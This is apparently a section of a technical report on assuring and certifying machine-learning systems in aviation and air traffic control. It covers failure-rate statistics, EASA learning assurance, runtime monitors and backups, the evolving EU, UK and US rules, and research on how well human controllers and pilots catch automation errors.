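The calculation behind the last two columns of the table assumes that a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then e^(−*rn*). After *n* hours with no failure, any rate that gave this result less than a 5% chance looks implausible. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

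To show a failure rate of one per billion hours, the system would have to run for about 3 billion hours without failing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to do this. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly speaking, any change to the software would also restart the count, because the earlier hours tested the old version.

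Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix faults, but this also required far too much testing. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would almost never fail together. But experiments had shown that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving that two versions were independent enough would take as much testing as measuring the software's reliability directly.

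Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer has no prior opinion of a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failure. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failure is about *t*/(*t* + *s*), so after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 1,000 more is one half. An observer can be more confident only with a strong prior reason to expect very few failures. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify a prior strong enough to support a claim of one in a billion.

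A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion hours in less than four years. Those hours would be good evidence about the conditions in the simulator, but the 3/*n* rule applies to real operations only as far as the simulator matches them. Engineers choose the simulated weather, traffic and faults, and at failure rates this low, the danger lies mostly in combinations that nobody thought to include.

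Evidence other than testing must supply the remaining confidence. For conventional software, it comes from careful development, analysis of the design, and sometimes mathematical proof. Littlewood and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, later explained how such evidence could justify more confidence than testing alone. Careful developers aim for software with no dangerous faults, which would never fail dangerously however long it ran. Evidence of good work makes it more probable that they succeeded, and a modest period of trouble-free service adds further confidence.

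Developers of learned models can rarely make this argument. Nobody expects training to eliminate every error in a climb predictor, so its developer has to estimate how often it will be wrong. A proposer who wants to use a learned model in a safety-related function therefore has to control the learning process and design the surrounding system so that the model's errors do little harm.

### Learning assurance, step by step

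Learning assurance is planned evidence that a trained model, its data and its training process meet their requirements. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, worked on an early version between 2020 and 2021. In a report quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), they identified the basic problem as a link between requirements and implementation that "is statistical rather than deterministic".

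Developers normally measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but this basic check does not work for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that one test case can achieve 100% coverage because every neuron takes some part in processing every input. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that the model is correct.

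Engineers usually draw conventional design and testing as a V, and EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. For example, suppose a provider wants to use the climb predictor from earlier in a Level 1A tool that highlights possible conflicts for a controller.

The provider first sets the operational design domain by listing the aircraft types, departure routes, altitudes, weather and radar sources for which the tool must work. It also specifies what should happen outside that domain and what counts as an acceptable prediction, for example one within 500 feet of the aircraft's actual altitude two minutes later. These limits have to match real operations. A tool that excluded thunderstorms would be easier to approve, but controllers couldn't use it when they were busiest.

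The provider then sets requirements for how accurate, complete and representative of the traffic the data must be. EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into many small boxes and check each for data, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Six variables, such as aircraft weight, temperature and wind, with ten bands each, produce a million boxes, and ten variables produce 10 billion. Heathrow, by comparison, has fewer than 250,000 departures a year. Many combinations are physically impossible, but the provider will still have to narrow the domain or justify the model's behaviour between its examples.

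Before training starts, the engineers divide the data into three sets: one to train the model, one to compare versions, and one for a final test. If radar readings from the same flight end up in both the training and test sets, the model will score well on climbs that were effectively in its training data. Splitting the data by whole days or by airport gives a more realistic score.

Engineers train the system offline and record the data, settings and tools used for each version so that an investigator can trace a fault to its origin. EASA's guidance focuses on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer.

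The next task is to show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well on examples it has not seen. EASA wants the developer to quantify this. Suppose the predictor makes no serious error in 10,000 independent test climbs. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 in 10,000. If controllers used it for 50 predictions an hour, that rate would allow a serious error every 67 hours. To show that serious errors occur no more than once every 100,000 hours, the provider would need 15 million error-free test climbs, or more than 60 years of Heathrow departures.

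A prediction error need not lead to a collision, because the controller may notice it, the conflict alert may sound, and most climbing aircraft are nowhere near another one. The safety assessment has to establish how much protection these barriers provide, and therefore how many errors the model may make. An assessor needs that analysis to judge whether the model is accurate enough.

To test robustness, engineers change the inputs slightly, by about as much as a sensor error would, and check that the prediction does not jump. They also try rare but possible cases, such as a very heavy aircraft on a hot day. Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. In 2017, researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for collision avoidance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the computation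 Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a later comparison of methods found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

Engineers often shrink a trained network or reduce the precision of its arithmetic to fit operational hardware, so the model that enters service may differ slightly from the one they trained. Even small differences can change an answer near a threshold. The provider therefore has to show that the conversion has not degraded the model. If the provider later changes the hardware, it has to work out which evidence it must produce again.

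Finally, people who did not build the model check the data, the learning process and the finished product against the original requirements. Conventional standards still apply to the code that runs the model. The developer must also provide explanations suited to engineers and to users, and record enough data during operation to monitor the tool and investigate incidents.

These steps make it easier to find errors and notice missing data. They do not yet have the kind of service record that supports DO-178C, because few learned systems have been in safety-related service for long. Completing every step is evidence of careful work, but nobody knows how well it predicts a low failure rate.

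### Monitors and simpler backups

Designers can reduce their reliance on the model by checking it while it runs. In the conflict tool, one monitor could check whether each flight lies within the operational design domain. Another could compare the predicted climb with the most the aircraft can achieve. If either check fails, the tool would switch to a conventional formula with wide safety margins and show the controller that it had done so. ASTM International, a standards body, has published F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems of this kind.

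The monitor has to catch an error while the backup can still correct it. A backup that needs a minute's warning to keep two aircraft apart is no use if it gets ten seconds. The monitor also needs sources of information that the model doesn't use, or one bad sensor could cause errors in both. But a very cautious monitor may switch to the backup so often that the model adds little.

Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that when a complex system has a backup simple enough that it may be free of faults, the combined failure rate is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the backup contains any fault. Suppose the AI fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours, which 30,000 failure-free hours would support, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the monitor and backup are faultless. The combined rate is then at most one in 10 million hours. That meets the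 limit for a hazardous failure but is 100 times too high for a catastrophic one. The engineers' 99.9% confidence is also a judgement that nobody can measure directly.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied a more exact form of backup for collision avoidance. The newest collision-avoidance logic, ACAS X, is in effect a large table that gives the best manoeuvre for each situation. One version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while the latest flight management computers from one major supplier have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

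The researchers compared the network with the table at every point and stored the correct answer wherever the two disagreed. In flight, the system would check these exceptions first and use the network only if none matched. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the table. The network and its exceptions together took up nearly 1,000 times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

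This achieves complete agreement with the table, but only at the points on its grid, and any error in the table would remain. The team also used simplified demonstration systems. In the horizontal one, both aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full operational versions are up to 10,000 times larger. More fundamentally, the method needs a complete list of correct answers. Engineers had already calculated one for collision avoidance, but none exists for aircraft climbs or thunderstorm reroutes, so those applications need monitors that check for implausible answers without a correct answer for comparison.

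It is also unclear how far a regulator will relax its requirements for a component that has a backup. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower assurance level if an independent one protects against its failure. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA currently allows no reduction for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant should settle this question before choosing an architecture, since the project's cost may depend on it.

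### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties do not apply directly to aircraft or air traffic systems. The Act instead affects aviation through Article 108, which amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law. When the European Commission writes rules for AI systems that serve as safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or drones, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant will therefore deal with the usual aviation authority under aviation rules.

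EASA drafted the first such rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. AIN reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that the public had three months to comment and that the proposal is meant to prepare for future requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

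The amount of evidence required depends on the application. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. An AI tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output without a full, independent check, but may not need it if someone does that check. In flow management, a claim that "a human reviews everything" could therefore reduce the evidence the provider has to supply, so the provider has a reason to measure how thoroughly managers check recommendations.

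According to the blog 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, the proposal's scope clause, DS.AI.010, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in service. EASA's summary doesn't mention the exclusion, so applicants should check the clause itself.

EASA's existing guidance appears to be stricter. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as accepting, for now, only applications whose learned components contain no items at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. If the blog's account of the proposal is correct, the new rules could cover a function whose failure would be hazardous, which the current guidance excludes.

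EASA's 2025 proposal is generic, and the agency planned a second for 2026 to fit the first one's requirements into the rules for each area of aviation. The rulemaking plan lists many regulations to be amended, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment, aircrew and controller licensing. EASA's September 2026 list of recent publications included the first proposal but not the second. Until EASA and the Commission complete both stages, the specifications indicate the agency's thinking but do not have the force of law.

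The European Commission (2025) proposed a "digital omnibus" that would simplify the AI Act and amend Regulation 2018/1139 on aviation. The National Law Review reported that the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay probably affects EASA's schedule more than the evidence applicants must provide, because aviation's detailed requirements come from EASA's rules. Applicants should check the final text for changes to the aviation regulation.

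For current projects, EASA fills the gap with special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that its certification rules do not cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is one for small aeroplanes. The existing rules had no adequate requirements for explainability or ethical assessment, so the condition requires applicants to meet each relevant objective in the agency's first concept paper on machine learning, which covered only Level 1. EASA added Level 2 in 2024. In June 2026 it published a draft third edition (EASA, 2026) that explores Level 3 and also covers symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

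### The United Kingdom, the United States and the missing standard

The AI Act does not apply to approvals by the UK Civil Aviation Authority. The authority has consulted on a special condition for machine learning that consists of EASA's 2022 document with a British cover page, so an applicant could use much of the same evidence with both regulators. However, the UK text refers to the 2021 edition of the concept paper, so it contains no objectives for a Level 2 system and omits EASA's later revisions. The consultation also does not show that the authority has adopted the condition, and applicants should ask which version it will apply.

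The FAA has started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap proposes that companies first use AI where a failure would have only minor effects, then move to more critical functions as they and the agency gain experience. Small drones are another place to start. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough even for a system that could make a drone lose control, because far fewer people would be at risk than on an airliner.

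For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on acceptable evidence in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer, obtained one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network meets existing requirements, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report (one of the three works for Collins). This is a useful precedent for low-risk advice, but it offers little guidance on assuring a level B function.

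An agreement on one project is also little help to other companies unless they can read it. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both regulators publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI. They warn that without common requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, which could make some safety improvements too expensive.

A shared standard should eventually reduce that cost. SAE International and EUROCAE, the US and European standards bodies, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, SAE International (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D,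 because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

Both regulators helped write the standard, and both have reservations about it. EASA wants it to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft, and worries that it will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has said it will expect measurements of the model itself, including its precision, expected error, the confidence in that estimate, sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. It also wants to know how the model behaves outside its operational design domain.

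The FAA's position is reasonable, because a well-documented process can still produce a poor model. But there are too few hours of operation to establish very low failure rates by measuring the finished model, so an assessor has to rely partly on how the developer built it. A company that wants approval in both the US and Europe should therefore plan to collect both kinds of evidence from the start, because records of the training data and process may be impossible to reconstruct later.

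## Designing a human role that still works when the AI fails

Most safety cases for AI also rely on a person to catch some of its errors. Occasional errors by the climb predictor were tolerable partly because a controller might notice them before two aircraft came too close. A designer who claims that the controller will notice nine errors in ten needs evidence for that figure, just as for the model's error rate. Experiments going back more than 30 years suggest such claims are often optimistic.

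"Human oversight" can also mean different jobs, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) arranges in order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over once the AI has failed or reached the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person must notice a bad output while the system appears to be working normally. In synergy, the person rejects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, reliably enough that the pair does better than either would alone. A Level 3A system depends on handover, while Levels 1B to 2B depend mainly on error detection. Proposals that promise synergy deserve some suspicion, because a 2024 review of 106 experiments from many fields, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

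### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why having a human supervisor does not by itself make a system safe. The paper is mainly about industrial plants run from control rooms, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates every task a machine can do. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

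Physical skill fades without use, especially the timing and size of control movements, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves is harder to recall when seldom used, and people acquire it mainly by acting and seeing the result. The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is probably already wrong.

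Watching is no easier, since even highly motivated people in laboratory studies could not look effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect these events, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, using more information, the person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

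Human factors specialists call the resulting loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. A controller supervising a Level 2B system would face it throughout a shift, because the system would resolve most conflicts and the controller would get little practice. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

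Her paper undermines the assumption that an automation failure hardly matters because someone is watching. It is an argument with few measurements of its own, and it gives no reason to think that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the human factors profession itself. Specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control with training, procedures, design and automation, yet few of these measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge had noticed something similar about procedures. Employers train operators to follow instructions, but instructions can't cover every event, so employers also rely on operators to work out what to do in the remaining cases.

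### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, first measured how over-reliance on automation affects performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one.

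When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well regardless of how reliable the automated routine was. This qualifies Bainbridge's point about vigilance, at least for half-hour sessions, and suggests that monitoring suffers when other tasks compete for attention. This is a problem for anyone who wants automation to free staff for other work, because that work would use up the attention that monitoring needs.

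Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that helped them deal with conflicts in simulated traffic. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable and improved the controllers' performance while reducing their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

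*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that both experts and beginners rely too heavily on automation, and that simple practice does not correct this. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the aid did not mention or to follow its advice when it is wrong. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second controller at the same screen is not an independent check.

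In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder. The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. That is roughly the step from Level 1A to Level 1B on EASA's scale, and at Level 1B the person still formally has full authority.

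Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find the effect among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Much of the evidence for it comes from students doing simplified tasks.

Two recent experiments at the University of Western Australia share that weakness but provide more detail. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 undergraduates about an hour of training and then three half-hour sessions of simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to decide which pairs would conflict. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

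The two groups caught a similar share of the missed conflicts, but the group whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer. In that time, an airliner in cruise covers about 1.6 nautical miles, so two approaching head-on get about 3.2 nautical miles closer. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles. The delay would matter little if the conflict were eight minutes away, but a great deal if it were one minute away.

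In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants software that failed only once. People who had working highlights as well as the automatic resolver noticed the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolver, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. When the highlights failed too, the share who missed the conflict was 15 points higher than with the resolver alone. People who had only the highlighting tool did worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher than that of people with a failed resolver.

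This does not fit the lumberjack analogy, under which the simpler tool should do less harm. The researchers think participants relied on the highlights to tell them where to look. Griffiths and colleagues found no such penalty, possibly because their participants saw six failures and learned to keep checking. A provider should therefore be wary of assuming that a Level 1A display is harmless just because the controller still makes every decision. If the display also backs up a more automated tool, the two should not depend on the same data, because a data fault could then remove both the solution and the controller's cue to look for one.

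### Which skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use and asking what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

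Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and people who learned to fly before automation was so common may have had more skill to begin with. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in 1983, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The result is worrying for air traffic control because a controller's work has no equivalent of hand-flying that might survive years of disuse. Nearly all of it is the kind of thinking that the pilots found difficult.

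### A more accurate AI can let more errors through

The number of AI errors that affect traffic depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the person catches. If an AI errs once in 1,000 decisions and a controller catches 90% of the errors, one decision in 10,000 is an uncaught error. Suppose the developer then improves the model until it errs once in 5,000 decisions, but the controller, who now seldom sees a mistake, catches only 40%. Uncaught errors rise to 1.2 in 10,000 decisions, even though the AI makes one-fifth as many errors as before.

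| AI errs once in | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, per 10,000 decisions | Time between AI errors at 50 decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions | 90% | 1.0 | 20 hours |
| 5,000 decisions | 40% | 1.2 | 100 hours |
| 5,000 decisions | 50% | 1.0 | 100 hours |
| 5,000 decisions | 90% | 0.2 | 100 hours |

The figures are invented, and no study has shown that catch rates in a control room would fall this far, but they do give a break-even point. When a model becomes five times more accurate, the operation gets safer only if the share of errors that people miss grows less than fivefold, in this case from 10% to less than 50%. A large enough improvement in the model makes the operation safer however much vigilance falls, because people cannot miss more errors than the AI makes. If an AI erred once in 100,000 decisions, only 0.1 errors per 10,000 decisions would get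 through with nobody checking.

A full calculation would also include good decisions that the person overrules for something worse, and it would weight errors by severity. The errors the person misses may well be the dangerous ones, because plausible mistakes are harder to spot than absurd ones.

A catch rate is far easier to measure than a failure rate of one in a million. If controllers in a simulator catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. But a controller who has just found one planted error will look hard for the next, so each person may yield only one or two realistic trials, and a provider could need close to a hundred controllers to estimate one catch rate.

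A short test could also make supervisors look better than they would be on a normal shift. In the 1993 experiment, over-reliance took about 20 minutes to appear. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulation with dense traffic of more than 15 aircraft, in which participants had eight minutes of high automation, eight with ordinary tools, then eight of high automation with malfunctions. That may be long enough to study how people react to a malfunction, but too short for over-reliance to develop.

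### What designers assumed about pilots

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered an area of storms over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the aircraft's speed. The captain had left the cockpit for a scheduled rest a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected.

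The design relied on the crew to recognise the loss of airspeed data, hold a suitable pitch and thrust, and work through a procedure. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could set the warning off again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

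The French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the expected response was possible. But the designers were wrong to rely on every crew to respond that way at night and without warning.

In its safety assessment of the flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin correcting it within about four seconds. It therefore rated an unintended activation of the software in normal flight as only a major failure. This assumption about pilots helped set the standard for the equipment. If Boeing had expected many crews to lose control, it would have rated the failure catastrophic, and relying on a single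 sensor would have been unacceptable.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by simulating the unwanted movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also triggered airspeed and altitude alerts and a vibrating control column that warned of a stall. The software acted again a few seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, and did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in October 2018. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. A House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

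The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim, which the software was acting through, and reached their destination. An off-duty pilot, who had no flying to do, was sitting behind them. One flight proves little, but the outcome fits the 1993 finding that people monitor well when they have no other task.

Neither aircraft used AI that learns from data, and both gave the crew many signs that something was wrong. A learned model operating outside its operational design domain may give no such signs. A proposer can still apply the lesson by writing down what the safety assessment expects the person to notice, do and finish, and how many seconds they have. The test should then reproduce the underlying fault and all the other alarms it would set off.

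### Explanations and familiar advice

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendations. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested this with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. A search program proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. In one condition, the screen showed only the recommended routes and instructions. In the other, it also showed a coloured map of the alternatives the program had explored, so that a controller could see, for example, that one aircraft had to turn left while another could safely continue.

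The map reduced mental workload, measured from electrical activity in the brain, and made both groups more willing to use the tool. These are benefits, but greater willingness to use a tool is harmful when the tool is wrong. The hypotheses concerned workload, acceptance and intention to use, not whether controllers would reject a bad solution.

In a study outside aviation, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation can make a wrong answer especially persuasive to someone with only 20 seconds to read it. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers valued explanations mainly when they disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision. At other times, explanations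 were often unnecessary and could add to their workload.

Controllers may benefit from knowing where a tool tends to fail. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers' current tools are not always dependable, but the work is safe because controllers can tell when a tool is unreliable and know how to work around it. The study concludes that AI tools need not be perfect either, provided controllers can recognise the tools' limits.

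Errors that controllers can anticipate are a more realistic aim than perfect accuracy, but learned models make that aim harder to achieve. If a conventional conflict alert always misjudges the same departure route, controllers soon learn to expect it. A neural network's weak spots may follow no pattern that they could learn. Showing the model's uncertainty would help, but developers do not always do this. In the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), the UK CAA reviewed a prototype assistant for en-route control. It found that the tool's forecasts seemed to lack any measure of confidence, and that nothing would detect a gradual decline in their accuracy. Both gaps make it hard for a controller to know when to doubt the tool.

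Another approach is to give controllers advice that resembles what they would have done. In MUFASA, a SESAR project, 16 professional controllers received conflict solutions that appeared to come from a computer. Some were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, though they still rejected some.

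A later SESAR project, MAHALO, trained models on controllers' decisions and varied how closely the advice matched the individual controller and how much of the reasoning behind it the display showed. Responses varied by type of advice and by controller, and showing more of the reasoning had no clear effect.

Both projects were largely about acceptance, which matters because a tool that controllers ignore has no benefits. But matching advice to a controller's own strategy makes it a weaker safeguard. A model that imitates the strategy is likely to share the controller's blind spots, and controllers tend to scrutinize familiar advice less. Advice from a different method would annoy them more but might catch more mistakes. A designer could have a separate program find safe solutions, then use the controller's preferences to choose among them, which would keep the safety check independent of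 the controller's habits.

### Sharing the work and keeping in practice

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during a shift. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy measured a benefit in 1996, using a flight simulation like the one from 1993. People who got the monitoring task back for ten minutes partway through were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. This evidence comes from a laboratory task, not control rooms, but few of the other remedies have direct evidence of this kind.

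Choosing when to switch is harder. Griffiths and colleagues asked participants to rate their workload, fatigue and trust on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point that workload rose above a person's own average, that person was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. Higher trust was associated with better detection, whereas in the group's earlier study it was associated with slower responses. Several of the earlier study's other findings were not replicated either, so the ratings are not yet reliable enough to control an operational system.

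Giving the AI more tasks when a controller is overloaded is risky, because the controller is then least able to catch its mistakes, and more automation may further slow recovery from a failure. It may be safer to limit the traffic entering the sector or open a second position, and to return tasks to the controller during quiet periods. People also need to know at all times which tasks are theirs. If the system reassigns tasks by itself, the person and the AI could each leave a conflict to the other.

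Manual practice addresses a different part of the problem. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots who had done more recent hand-flying controlled a simulated aircraft better. This was a correlation, not a trial of extra practice, but the FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions suit. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. For a controller, this could mean regular sessions with the conflict tool switched off, in traffic light enough for one person to handle. (Once a sector routinely takes more traffic than that, the practice has to move to a simulator.)

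Practice should improve handovers, because the person who takes over still knows how to do the job, but it helps less with detecting errors. The research on experts shows that a controller can be excellent at resolving conflicts by hand and still accept a bad suggestion. Casner's results suggest that practice should include thinking as well as handling, for example by having controllers predict conflicts before the tool displays them. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies for unfamiliar events.

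Occasional planted errors might keep people alert. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The 1993 experiment offers some support, because people detected more failures when reliability varied. But Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system deliberately made to fail more often. Nobody would plant a false clearance in live traffic, so for controllers, planted errors belong in the simulator or in a display that reveals the test before anyone can act on it.

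### Alerts that leave time to act

An alert can relieve people of monitoring they do badly, if it comes early enough and gives them new information. The SafeTeam project also developed a model that predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a safe landing. The model was trained on Airbus A320 flight data. When it predicted an unstable approach, it showed the pilots a text message but did not suggest a correction. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognised an unstable approach and knew what to do, so the tool would be nice to have but would not change their initial decisions.

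False alarms make such tools even less useful. Suppose 3% of approaches become unstable, and a model detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the normal ones. In 1,000 approaches, it would give 27 correct warnings and about 49 false ones. Pilots would soon learn that nearly two in three warnings were false. This proportion rises as the event becomes rarer, even for an accurate model, so developers should report the share of warnings that are correct as well as the share of events detected.

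An alert has to come early enough for the controller to act and the aircraft to respond. A controller taking back a conflict from a Level 3A system has to find the aircraft, understand why the AI could not resolve the conflict, check the surrounding traffic, choose a solution, speak the clearance and hear a correct readback. The aircraft then needs time to turn or climb. If trials show that the controller's steps take 90 seconds and the manoeuvre another 60, an alert two minutes before the conflict is too late. The design has to allow for slow responses, not just average ones, and for several alerts at once if one fault affects the whole sector.

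Automation can also hide a problem until little time is left to respond. Bainbridge pointed out that a control system may keep compensating for a growing fault, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. She recommended that the system monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual results, and that it fail obviously. A conflict tool could similarly warn the controller when the number of workable solutions is shrinking, well before none remain.

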